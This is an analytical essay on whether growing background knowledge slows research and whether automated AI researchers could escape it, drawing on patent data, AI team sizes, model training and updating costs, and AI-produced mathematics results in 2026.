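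The burden of knowledge may also explain some of what looks like lower ability. In patent records, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. Ekerdt and Wu treat this as suggestive evidence of falling ability, but acknowledge that it could partly reflect experience, if the burden has changed how much inventors gain from each year of work. An equally talented inventor who knew a smaller part of the field could also receive fewer citations.

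Researchers' average ability stops falling once research stops taking a larger share of the workforce, so Ekerdt and Wu call this effect transitional. The burden, however, keeps growing as long as knowledge deepens faster than people can learn it. Economists who treat the fall in ability as permanent will therefore predict too little growth. Ekerdt and Wu find that separating the two causes makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which in one standard model adds half a percentage point a year.

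### Perhaps the ideas are still coming

Alternatively, researchers may be as productive as ever, but the economy may benefit less from their ideas. Most economy-wide studies measure research by its effect on productivity growth, which also depends on whether firms adopt new ideas, grow and displace their rivals.

Goldschlag and Ozimek, writing for the Economic Innovation Group's newsletter, base this case on a study by Fort, Goldschlag, Liang, Schott and Zolas. The study follows American businesses over more than four decades and splits the path from research to growth into two steps. First, firms spend money on research and get ideas, which the study tracks through patents. Firms now get at least as many ideas per dollar as they used to, and perhaps more. Second, those ideas help the firm grow, and that link has stayed strong and fairly stable.

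The decline in total growth came from the part that all firms share, whether or not they have new ideas. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest several possible reasons, such as slower growth in the labour supply, slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, and large companies using political connections to hold off competitors. They don't claim to know which matters most.

If this is right, the economy-wide figures exaggerate any slowdown in research, and the burden has less to explain. But patents are an imperfect record of ideas, since firms can patent more for legal or strategic reasons. Jones also cites studies from 1984 and 1993 that found the opposite trend, with patents per research worker, or per dollar of research, falling across countries and in American manufacturing.

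The argument also can't explain the decline in research productivity for computer chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress there by transistor counts, which don't depend on how quickly other firms adopt the chips or how many start-ups a country has. Lower ability doesn't explain much of the decline either. Even if the average chip researcher were half as able as in the early 1970s, the 18-fold increase in researchers would still be a ninefold increase in total ability. Most of the decline in that industry must come from duplication, fishing out, the burden of knowledge and the arithmetic of proportional growth.

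### What share is left for the burden?

Nobody has measured the burden's share of the slowdown. Jones argues from the patent data that δ is greater than 1/ε, which makes the burden term positive, but doesn't estimate how large it is. Bloom and colleagues measure the whole decline. Ekerdt and Wu separate out researchers' ability but combine the burden and fishing out in a single number.

If we ignore duplication, that number corresponds to χ − β(δ − 1/ε) in Jones's formula, which is the help or hindrance from existing technology minus the burden. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that it would be about −0.8 if researchers' ability had not changed. In their class of models, long-run growth is inversely proportional to 1 minus this number, so growth 1.85 times as high means the number rises from about −0.8 to roughly zero.

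A value of zero would mean that, once ability is accounted for, fishing out and the burden together have not, on balance, slowed American research since 1960. There could still be a burden, because better instruments, computers and methods may have made χ positive and cancelled it out. In the earlier example the burden term was 1, so a χ of 1 would offset it completely. Researchers relieved of the burden would then make faster progress than humans ever have, even though the human record showed no sign of the burden.

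But the estimate depends heavily on the data and the period. Ekerdt and Wu report that the economy-wide figures of Bloom and colleagues imply −2.1, which would allow for large effects from both fishing out and the burden. They also cite a study by Peters that used the forced movement of people into Germany after the Second World War and arrived at 0.88. Estimates this far apart tell us little about the combined size of the two effects, and even less about the burden's share.

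Another approach is to estimate how much output researchers should have lost by becoming narrower. In Jones's model, team size is roughly 1 divided by each researcher's breadth of expertise. The average American patent had 35% more inventors in the late 1990s than in 1975. If all of that growth came from narrower expertise, breadth fell by about a quarter. Each inventor's output would then have fallen by 14% if β is 0.5, or by 26% if β is 1.

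Over a period of that length, a sixfold rise in researchers over 57 years corresponds to research productivity falling by a little over half. Narrower expertise would then account for between a fifth and two fifths of the decline, measured in logarithms so that the separate causes add up. But much of the growth in teams had other causes. If accumulated knowledge caused only a quarter of it, close to the rough share that Agrawal and colleagues found in the fields of mathematics where Soviet researchers were strong, the burden would explain only between a twentieth and a tenth of the decline.

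These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows β, and its true value could be well outside that range. The figures also omit the years researchers lose to longer training and the time teams spend on coordination, both of which would raise the burden's share of the slowdown. Still, the burden would be the main cause only if β were high or these losses were large.

Estimating β well would require people whose breadth changed for reasons unrelated to their talent. Comparing generalists with specialists isn't enough, because people who master several fields may have been more capable to begin with. A university that suddenly required its science students to study a second field, for instance, might offer a fairer test, if researchers could follow the graduates long enough to see what they discovered.

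### Which causes would also slow machines?

Fishing out would slow automated researchers too, although more capable ones might find the remaining improvements sooner.

With automated researchers, adding the same number of workers would still produce a smaller percentage increase as the workforce grew. An improvement that let a developer's chips run a thousand more copies of a model would double a workforce of one thousand but add only a tenth to a workforce of ten thousand. Duplicated work could also persist, since thousands of similar systems may well pursue the same idea.

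Falling average ability, by contrast, would not apply to machines. A company that doubles its human research staff may have to hire people it would previously have rejected, but a company that runs twice as many copies of the same model gets the same ability from every copy. Falling ability among humans still matters for forecasts about machines. If the human researchers in the historical record were becoming less able, research effort grew less than their number did, and each unit of effort achieved more than the forecasts assume.

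The burden term would also disappear for a system that was already expert in the whole circle and could stay expert as knowledge deepened. In Jones's model, each researcher pays for their own education, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training one system over all its copies.

If ideas translate poorly into growth, AI research would take longer to benefit the economy, even if the research itself didn't slow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses". Goldschlag and Ozimek respond that millions of new researchers might not produce a boom if their ideas spread slowly from the firms that have them. An AI company that improves its own training software doesn't have this problem, because it can use the improvement at once.

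## Is the burden growing in AI research itself?

Automated AI researchers would start work in AI itself, so the burden of knowledge matters more there than in drug or aircraft research. If that burden is light for human AI researchers, machines that escape it will gain little.

### Harrison's study

In *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, Charlie Harrison looked for the burden of knowledge in AI papers. Harrison searched the database Semantic Scholar for work in AI and related subjects. From about 328,000 results, he kept 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-standing journals and conferences. Sticking to the same venues helps because some expect more references than others. A second set contained 1,422 papers with more than 15 citations each, posted since 2012 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review.

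In both sets, the average numbers of authors and references per paper rose up to 2023, and they rose faster on arXiv. Harrison saw this as good evidence that AI researchers need more background knowledge than they used to, as similar studies had found in mathematics and economics.

Those other studies also looked at researchers' ages, their specialisation and the papers of first-time authors. Harrison's analysis covered none of these, so the larger teams and longer reference lists could come from established academics, who may collaborate and cite more. Harrison thought it about 80% likely that the trends would also appear among first-time authors.

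The choice of papers may matter too. The 12 venues leave out NeurIPS, now the most prominent machine learning conference, because the search found so few of its early papers. The 15-citation minimum for arXiv papers could exaggerate the growth in team size. Papers by teams tend to attract more citations, and recent papers had less time to reach 15, so the filter may have favoured large teams more in later years.

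In a comment on the post, Aaron Scher blamed publishing norms instead. Scher's impression was that graduate students now face pressure to write more papers, and that joining other people's projects is one way to do so. Harrison conceded that the original wording was "overly strong" and called the results a weak addition to an already strong case for a growing burden. Harrison also said that academic norms can't explain why teams have grown on patents. That is a fair point about invention in general, but it doesn't show why teams have grown on AI papers.

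Scher suggested comparing how fast the numbers of AI papers and AI researchers grow. If the number of papers grew faster, as Scher expected, ideas would seem to be getting easier to find. But Scher's explanation for this was pressure to publish more, which would raise the number of papers per researcher even if good ideas were as hard to find as ever.

Counting papers per author is even less reliable. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that the number of authors per AI preprint rose between 2001 and 2019, as did the number of preprints per person among people who had posted AI preprints before 2000. If two people who used to write one paper each now write both together, their papers per person double, but they still produce only two papers in total.

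### Larger teams

Teams in AI research have kept growing. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that papers averaged about two authors in 2000 and about four by 2019, with little change between 2005 and 2012. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, extend this record using about 127,000 AI preprints.

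| Authors' employers | Authors per paper, 2021 | Authors per paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 3.84 | 4.77 |
| Companies only | 4.63 | 7.73 |
| Both | 5.70 | 7.01 |
| All papers, including unknown employers | 4.38 | 5.55 |

More than a third of the 2025 papers came from teams whose employers were unknown. When Maganur and Kejriwal used hand-checked samples to distribute these papers among the other groups, the average company team still grew from 4.48 to 6.95 members.

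Other fields show the same growth. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports that authors per paper have increased since 2000 in every field it covers, with computer science rising from 2.6 to 4.6 by 2024. Either changing norms or a growing burden of knowledge across fields could explain this. A few very long author lists also raise the averages. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which found growth in all five subfields it studied, cites a computer vision paper with 100 authors that summarised a competition and credited the members of the participating teams.

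Teams grew much faster in companies than in universities, and the size of the projects explains the growth in company teams better than pressure on graduate students does. Three people wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom. Eight wrote the 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and 31 wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists well over 80 researchers and engineers.

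But a model report's author list, like a film's credits, covers the many jobs involved in building a large model, such as collecting data, keeping thousands of chips running, training and testing. Someone who knew how to do all of these jobs would still need many years to do them. A project can need a large team because no one person knows enough or because there is too much work, and only the first reason is part of the burden of knowledge.

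Author lists rarely help to separate division of labour from narrow knowledge. Google's first *Gemini* (2023) report sorts people into core contributors and contributors, which indicates how much each person did but not what only that person knew. DeepSeek lists its researchers and engineers together, alphabetically by first name. These companies do divide labour, but that isn't a measure of how narrow each person's knowledge is.

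Conference records are hard to interpret for a different reason: researchers can change where they publish without changing what they study. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with human language. The share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026. Jurgens attributes the shift more to changing publication habits than to changes of topic, so it does not necessarily mean that the researchers became broader. Publishing at a general conference also has a benefit, as Jurgens estimates that a paper there gets 75–118% more citations than it would have at a language conference.

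### How long is the climb?

AI may have a light burden because much of its useful knowledge is recent. A student who wants to improve language models can skip most of the hand-written rule systems that AI researchers worked on in the 1980s.

The age of references supports this. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. The average age of a reference in AI papers fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022, while in the branch of mathematics they studied, it rose from about 15 years to 17. Among language papers, the share of references at least ten years old fell from 14% to below 4%. Reference lists would have had to become at least three and a half times as long to include the same number of old references. So AI papers may cite more work than before, as Harrison found, but it is mostly new work.

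Nguyen and Eger think that AI knowledge goes out of date quickly. The field's rapid growth must also have contributed, because when most papers are new, most references will be too. Researchers don't usually cite what everyone in the field has to know, such as calculus or the standard way to train a neural network. These figures show that AI researchers draw less on old papers, but the list of basics they have to learn could still be growing.

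How soon people start contributing is another measure of the burden. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) reports that half of those who published in the main archive of natural language processing research in 2018 had first published there in 2017 or 2018. About 45% were publishing there for the first time. Some had surely published elsewhere, and many probably worked under experienced supervisors. A fast-growing field also has many newcomers, however much they need to learn. If the number of active authors doubles in two years and nobody leaves, half of them must have arrived in that time. Still, a field that required very long training could hardly grow so fast.

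Most of these newcomers were not making major discoveries, so the people at leading companies are a better test. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart studied the people behind five DeepSeek papers. The 31 who worked on all five averaged more than 1,500 citations, which Johnston and Zegart took as proof that DeepSeek's success didn't come from inexperienced talent. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* compares this average with the median for OpenAI's team, which was 338 citations.

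That comparison makes the gap look too large, because a few highly cited people can raise an average far above the median. Johnston and Zegart's *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* later gave medians for DeepSeek too. The original medians were about 700 citations for the 31 regular contributors and 249 for all DeepSeek researchers, so OpenAI's median of 338 fell between them. OpenAI's team also had a median h-index of 6, meaning that a typical member had six papers with at least six citations each. An active researcher can reach that within a few years.

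Citation counts are a poor measure of a researcher's training, since company researchers may publish little and a single famous paper can receive thousands of citations. But these records suggest that people can do important work at the frontier of AI without a long academic career, even if it helps to have a core of experienced researchers.

If the frontier of AI research moves so quickly that knowledge lasts only a few years, researchers have to keep learning throughout their careers, even if they needed little training to start. The time they spend on this doesn't make them start later, so their starting age doesn't reflect it. The burden of knowledge in AI may therefore come more from staying current than from initial training.

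### Crowding around the winning idea

AI research may also be running short of ideas for a reason unrelated to how much people must learn. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, they argue that each breakthrough draws researchers away from the alternatives that the next one will need.

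To measure attention, they picked the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to calculate how unequally papers were spread across these words each year. The coefficient is 0 when all the words are equally common and close to 1 when a few dominate. It was stable until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the birth and death of ideas, treating each noun as an idea. A noun counted once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and died if it then failed to meet that standard for three years. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined both times. The number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough and then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer.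 Another drop seems to have begun since large language models arrived, but they say it is too early to be sure. They found the same cycle in structural biology.

Their explanation is that breakthroughs combine existing ideas, so a field that abandons all but its most popular approach has fewer ideas to combine. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they came to dominate AI, and their revival depended on some researchers continuing to work on them.

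Crowding limits what the field works on, rather than what each person knows, so it can move in the opposite direction from the burden of knowledge. When researchers in vision and language all adopt the Transformer, each has less to learn to understand the others' work, but fewer people are developing anything else. A system that had read every old paper might rediscover some abandoned ideas, but it would still have to do the work that nobody had done on them since. Unlike fishing out, crowding can be reversed if researchers spread out again.

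The evidence for crowding is stronger than the evidence that it slows progress. Counting nouns misses new ideas with old names, such as "attention" and "diffusion", which were ordinary words before they became AI methods. Large language models also appeared in the years when researchers' focus narrowed most. Concentrating on a successful method may speed up progress for a long time before the lack of alternatives becomes a problem.

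Two of the study's other results bear more directly on the burden. Lu and colleagues recorded 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54% of them ended in AI, so outsiders can evidently get in. Researchers were most likely to move at an "age" of 31.8, which Lu and colleagues describe as mid-career. But their supplement defines age as years since a first paper, which would make these researchers veterans. Either way, they counted a researcher as having moved into AI if AI papers outnumbered the researcher's other papers in a single year, which could take only a collaboration or two.

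The other result points towards a heavier burden. Between 2017 and 2025, peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, which could mean that each reviewer knows a smaller part of the field. The fall could also reflect an influx of new reviewers, or overworked conferences matching experts with the wrong papers, and Lu and colleagues consider both explanations likely. The earliest reviews also came mainly from one conference, so a change in the mix of venues may have contributed.

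### How large is the burden likely to be?

Team sizes allow the same rough estimate for AI as for patents. The average AI team grew by 27% between 2021 and 2025, so if narrower expertise caused all of that growth, each researcher's breadth fell by about a fifth. Jones's model links breadth to output through a parameter, β. If β is 1, output per researcher fell by the same fraction, or about 6% a year. If β is 0.5 and narrower expertise caused only a quarter of the growth, roughly the share found in the Soviet mathematics study, output per researcher fell by about 0.7% a year.

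At Forethought's pace of about one doubling in software efficiency every six months, the burden would reduce human researchers' output by between 0.4% and 3% per doubling. The figures for company teams would be a little more than twice as high.

The lower end of the range is more likely because publishing norms and the amount of work explain much of the growth in teams, AI papers rely less and less on old research, and newcomers contribute quickly. This estimate leaves out the time researchers spend keeping up with new work, which could be considerable in a fast-moving field. Even so, the burden is probably growing too slowly in AI to explain much of any slowdown.

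A burden that grows slowly can already be large. If the average team of 5.55 people existed only because each member knew so little of the field, and β were 0.5, someone who knew all of it would have ideas about 2.4 times as often as they do. The real advantage would be smaller, since many co-authors are there to share the work. But machines that escaped the burden would get most of the benefit when they took over from people with narrower knowledge, and only a little more each year after that.

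## How would an AI researcher reach the frontier, and at what cost?

Machines would get this benefit only if they had learned the field well themselves. A developer pays for most of that learning when it trains a model, and for the rest whenever the model has to learn something newer.

### One education for many copies

A person reaches the frontier through school, a degree, usually a doctorate, and then years of reading and practice among experienced colleagues.

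A language model first learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve these predictions, and in the process the model picks up facts and methods from every field. Developers then train it on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs and programs. Every copy of the trained model has the same knowledge.

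The cost of educating each AI researcher therefore depends on the number of copies. As an invented example, suppose a human scientist's higher education takes ten years, costs $50,000 a year including lost wages, and leads to 35 years of research. That adds about $14,000 to the cost of each year of research. Suppose also that training a model costs $1 billion and the developer replaces it after a year.

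| Researchers at work | Training cost per human, per year of research | Training cost per AI copy, per year of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $14,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | $14,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $14,000 | $1,000 |

With these figures, the model is cheaper to educate per copy than a scientist once there are more than 70,000 copies. If reaching the frontier took two more years of study, every scientist would have to spend those years. If the training run became ten times as expensive, a developer with a million copies would pay $10,000 for each, still less than the figure for a human.

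This comparison leaves out that when the stock of chips is fixed, training a model leaves fewer chips to run researchers. A developer that uses a third of its chips for training gives up a third of the researchers it could have had. The humans in the example give up a smaller share, because they spend ten years out of 45, or 22% of their time, in education.

The burden of knowledge depends on whether the share of chips used for training grows. If a deeper frontier doubled the amount of training needed each year, and nothing else changed, training would take two thirds of the chips and the number of copies would halve. Better training methods would reduce the share. Much of the training also goes into making a model more capable, which developers would want even if the frontier did not advance.

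### The case for escape

Benjamin Jones bases his hopes for AI on its wide knowledge. In the San Francisco talk, he compares research to walking down an endless hallway of closed doors. Most open onto a broom closet, but a few lead to a palace. People search near the part of the hallway they know, and an economist can't suddenly take up rocket science. A model trained on all available text knows something about the whole hallway, and each question it answers costs very little.

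Jones's examples don't show this breadth. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts the shapes of proteins. Each system works with one kind of data. They show that a machine can search a narrow area far more thoroughly than people can, which is valuable but different from combining ideas from distant fields.

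In *A golden age of science is coming*, Smith (2026) goes further than Jones and writes that AI "annihilates" the burden because it can take in the whole literature extremely quickly. Smith allows that AI might still run into diminishing returns eventually, so the claim is about the burden, not fishing out.

Recent experience supports Smith on speed. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, 24 days later, it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By comparison, great human innovators at the end of the twentieth century began their active careers at about 31. The 24 days probably leave out a lot of earlier work, since a company can start from an earlier model and reuses data and methods that took years to develop. But the next model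 can reuse that work too, whereas each new person has to learn from scratch.

An AI researcher must also go beyond what is already known. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes models that share existing knowledge from models that create new knowledge. The first kind learn mainly from human judgements, so they can answer questions up to the limit of human expertise but rarely beyond it. One query gives roughly what an expert would say, and asking again adds little. The second kind learn by testing their answers against reality, for example by running a program to see how fast it is, and it can be worth using billions of their tokens on a single problem.

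Smith's argument is strongest for the first kind of model, because copying makes knowledge easy to share. An automated researcher would also have to be the second kind, and it would still have costs after reaching the frontier.

### Keeping up after training

A model's weights contain nothing published after its training data end, and in mathematics even a few weeks can now make a difference. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that narrowed down where the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, that all these zeros lie on a single line. A model whose training data ended between those dates would have learned the weaker result as the latest one.

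A copy can read newer work on the job, but it can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of a million tokens would hold about 66 papers of 15,000 tokens each. The roughly 127,000 AI preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal used to study team sizes would fill about 1,900 such windows. An AI researcher can search for relevant papers and take notes on them, as people do, but it has to judge which papers are relevant before reading them.

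A model's weights can hold much more than its context window, but not everything. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each and is trained on 20 trillion tokens of about four bytes each. The text is 80 times as large as the model, so the model can't store it word for word. It tends to learn best what the text repeats often, which is a problem at the frontier, where only one or two papers may mention a new result. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Udandarao and colleagues, which found that the performance of models trained on images and text improved on a concept only with exponentially more examples of it. If each equal step of improvement takes ten times as many examples, a concept with ten examples is two steps behind one with a thousand.

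Developers can update the weights with further training, but training a neural network on new material can damage what it has already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually limit this damage by mixing old material in with the new, which makes the update take more computation. They then have to test the new version for lost abilities and changed behaviour before relying on it.

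So a developer has to choose between frequent updates and letting each copy do more reading. A simple model shows how the cost behaves. Suppose an update costs F, the developer starts N research projects a day, and each day that passes since the last update adds r to what a project must spend on reading. With an update every T days, the average project starts T/2 days after the last one. Its share of the learning costs is

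F/(N × T) + r × T/2

The first term is each project's share of the update, and the second is the project's own reading. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens when T is √(2F/(N × r)). The total per project is then √(2F × r/N).

In an invented example, an update costs $10 million, there are 100,000 projects a day, and each project needs ten cents of extra reading for every day since the last update. The developer would minimize total cost by updating about every 45 days, and each project would cost about $4.50 in reading and its share of the update. If new results appeared a hundred times as fast, each day's results would cost $10 to read, updates would come every four or five days, and the cost per project would rise to about $45.

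The number of projects appears under the square root too. If ten times as many projects produced ten times as many results, the developer would update ten times as often, but the learning cost per project would stay at $4.50. By contrast, when the numbers of human scientists and papers both grow tenfold, each scientist has ten times as much to read, or keeps up with a tenth as large a share of the field.

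The result depends on F staying constant. If updates became more expensive as knowledge deepened, or if forgetting became harder to prevent, the burden would return as a cost to the developer. That cost would rise only with the square root of F, because the developer could update less often.

### What nobody wrote down

A model can learn from text only what people have written down. A model trained on every document available when Hoff and Mazor planned their microprocessor might still have needed Faggin to turn the plan into a working chip.

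AI research has unwritten knowledge of its own, such as which early signs suggest a large training run is going wrong. But AI researchers work on computers, so their work leaves a much fuller record than a chemist's work at a bench. A company's code, experiment logs and internal messages record many failed attempts that never appear in papers. The company can train its models on this material, which its competitors lack. Cunningham notes a similar but milder effect in programming, where people use language models more for popular languages than for proprietary ones.

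Models can also develop know-how through practice, as they do when trained on tasks whose results can be checked. This is easy when an attempt takes seconds, as with a short program, but much harder when an attempt means training a large model for weeks, because no developer can afford thousands of tries. An AI researcher may therefore be weakest in the same areas where human researchers learn slowly from a few expensive attempts.

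An AI researcher would still have one advantage, because a developer can collect what happened to every copy and train the next version on all of it. One model can therefore learn from thousands of careers' worth of experience. A human laboratory loses much of a senior researcher's experience when that person retires.

### Reading what machines write

Automated researchers would also add to what there is to learn. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton said he cared about more than a dozen of those problems and expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months.

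The model that wrote the manuscripts could read them much faster. If they average 40 pages, at 800 tokens a page, the whole release comes to about 23 million tokens. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result took between one and 20 million tokens to produce, so reading everything once would take about as many tokens as producing one of the results at the top of that range. That is reasonable for one copy of the model, but it would be wasteful for a million copies to each do the same reading, so here too it would make sense to put the results into the weights.

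Checking the results takes additional work. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a level of error that Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at the frontier. But errors spread when results depend on one another. For example, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for each equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and this proof depends on two other new results in the release. If one paper in 40 had a serious flaw, a proof that relied on ten other papers would have about a 22% chance of relying on at least one flawed paper.

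Mathematics has an unusually good remedy for this. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The October result on the zeta function takes 199 pages to prove, but its formal statement is nine lines. Someone who trusts Lean can read those nine lines to see what the computer has verified, then use the result without following the proof.

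A reader who wants to build on the ideas still has to understand them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 cases could do new things with them, some of practical value. Aaronson adds that people could instead leave the understanding to AI. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data" and reports that it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

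AI research has no equivalent of Lean for most of its claims. To find out whether a new training method works, someone usually has to train a model with it, and the results of small experiments don't always hold in large ones. Automated AI researchers may therefore need very little compute to read each other's work but still need a lot to find out which claims are true.

### Would specialists come back?

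If models trained further on one field did much better in it than general models, developers might end up with a workforce of specialists again.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems need to specialise. GNoME and AlphaFold are specialists, and Zampa's review of studies from 2023 and 2024 found that language models generally didn't beat systems built for a particular text-sorting task. But Cunningham points out that newer discovery methods can adapt to almost any optimisation problem. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, improved data centre scheduling, simplified a chip design and sped up the training of a language model it runs on. It also found new algorithms in mathematics and computer science.

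OpenAI's mathematics model covered most branches of mathematics, each of which normally takes a person years to enter. But mathematics may have been a large part of its training, so the model is better evidence of breadth within mathematics than across the sciences.

A specialist model might outperform a general one for two reasons. First, it may work with a different kind of data, such as protein structures instead of text. A general AI researcher could use that model as a tool, as a biologist uses a microscope, and would need to know only what it does and when to trust it. The second reason, and the only one that resembles the human burden of knowledge, is that a general model may not have learned enough about a field, or may lose some of its knowledge of one field when it trains on another.

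Even then, specialising would cost much less for a machine than for a person. Suppose a developer splits its million copies into 1,000 specialities and spends $1 million on further training for each speciality. This adds $1 billion, or $1,000 per copy, which doubles the training cost in the earlier example but leaves it far below the human figure. If the developer needed a different kind of expert, it could train one from the general model instead of searching for someone like Faggin.

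Some models already specialise in a single problem. Cunningham cites TTT-Discover, a 2026 method that lets a model keep learning while it works. Its developers tried it on problems in mathematics, chip programming, algorithm design and biology, and report that it set new records on almost all of them. An AI company could use this approach to turn a copy of a model into a temporary expert on one problem, while keeping the general version for everything else.

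A team of narrow models would still have to combine its knowledge, and could lose some of the creativity that comes from one researcher having all the ideas. So a return to specialisation would bring back part of the problem human researchers face, but without the years of training or the difficulty of changing fields.

### Do the mathematics results show that breadth works?

Jones's argument implies that researchers who know more fields will find combinations that others miss. OpenAI's October release is the best place so far to look for such combinations, because one model worked on problems from across mathematics.

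OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and obtained results on 372. Leech and colleagues report that the company counts 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000.

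djbinder's count shows how unusual this period has been. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months before December 2026. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

Some of the proofs do combine distant ideas. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick that replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer and Sabine Braun used it in a paper on the curvature of shapes, and Hannah Alpert extended their work in a later paper. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". This is what the argument from breadth predicts, since experts on either problem might never have come across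 the trick.

But the model may have succeeded because it was better at mathematics or because OpenAI tried so many problems. Effort explains some of the success. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about 11 times the average, or between $1,100 and $11,000. That is still very little for a major open problem, so a huge effort on each one can't be the main explanation. The zeta function result is an exception. OpenAI didn't obtain it through the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues think it took far more computing power than the others.

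Greater ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. Earlier language models had also trained on text from every branch of mathematics, but they didn't solve these problems. If breadth alone were enough, they should have done much better. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, had used ChatGPT many times to try to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F before OpenAI's newer model settled it. Wu suspected that the earlier attempts had lacked the newest model or enough tokens.

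The argument from breadth can still hold if breadth is more useful to abler researchers. A strong mathematician may gain a great deal from having read everything, even though a weak one gains little. But the jump in results between model generations mainly measures the change in ability, and we can't tell from it how much worse the new model would have done if it had known only one branch of mathematics.

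Many of the proofs may also have needed depth more than breadth. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as a way to make two existing comparison methods compatible. This combines ideas, but both come from the part of number theory where specialists were already looking. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, which can be easier to find by searching widely, so the model did not mainly use its speed to hunt for them. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

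A fairer test of breadth would compare AI proofs with human proofs of similar difficulty and measure the distance between the fields each proof draws on. Developers could also train two equally capable models, one on all of mathematics and one on a single branch, and test both on the same problems from that branch. If the broader model did no better, most of its advantage over people would have to come from ability and speed.

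The results are strong evidence about training time and team size. A single agent working for a few hours did work that might have required a person with years of preparation, or a team with several specialities. It is much less clear whether the combinations were beyond human specialists.

### Better on familiar ground

A model that learns from existing text may struggle where little has been written. Zampa tested this with economics papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, in which AI agents do everything from collecting the data to preparing the manuscript. A language model then compares pairs of papers, including human papers from leading journals, and the results give each paper an Elo rating, as in chess.

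To measure how crowded a paper's topic was, Zampa compared its abstract with nearly 1.7 million other economics abstracts and scored its similarity to the 100 closest. The main analysis included 928 AI papers and 41 human ones. Among the AI papers, those on topics one standard deviation more crowded were rated 45 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point lead means a 56% chance of winning. Among the human papers, the estimate was only 11 points.

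This suggests a different kind of pivot penalty. Human researchers do worse as they move away from their own earlier work, while Zampa's agents seem to do worse as they move away from all existing work. An AI researcher could then move easily between established fields but struggle at the frontier of each, where it has the least to learn from. That would be a serious weakness, because research happens at the frontier.

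The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. With only 41 human papers, the effect of crowding on them could be anywhere from −34 to 56 points, so crowding might help both groups equally. The difference between the groups was statistically significant on a second, more cautious rating but not on Elo. The judge was also a language model and may have preferred familiar topics. Zampa thinks it would then have favoured human papers on familiar topics too, but 41 papers are too few to settle that. Crowding also made only a modest difference compared with the human papers' average lead of 480 points.

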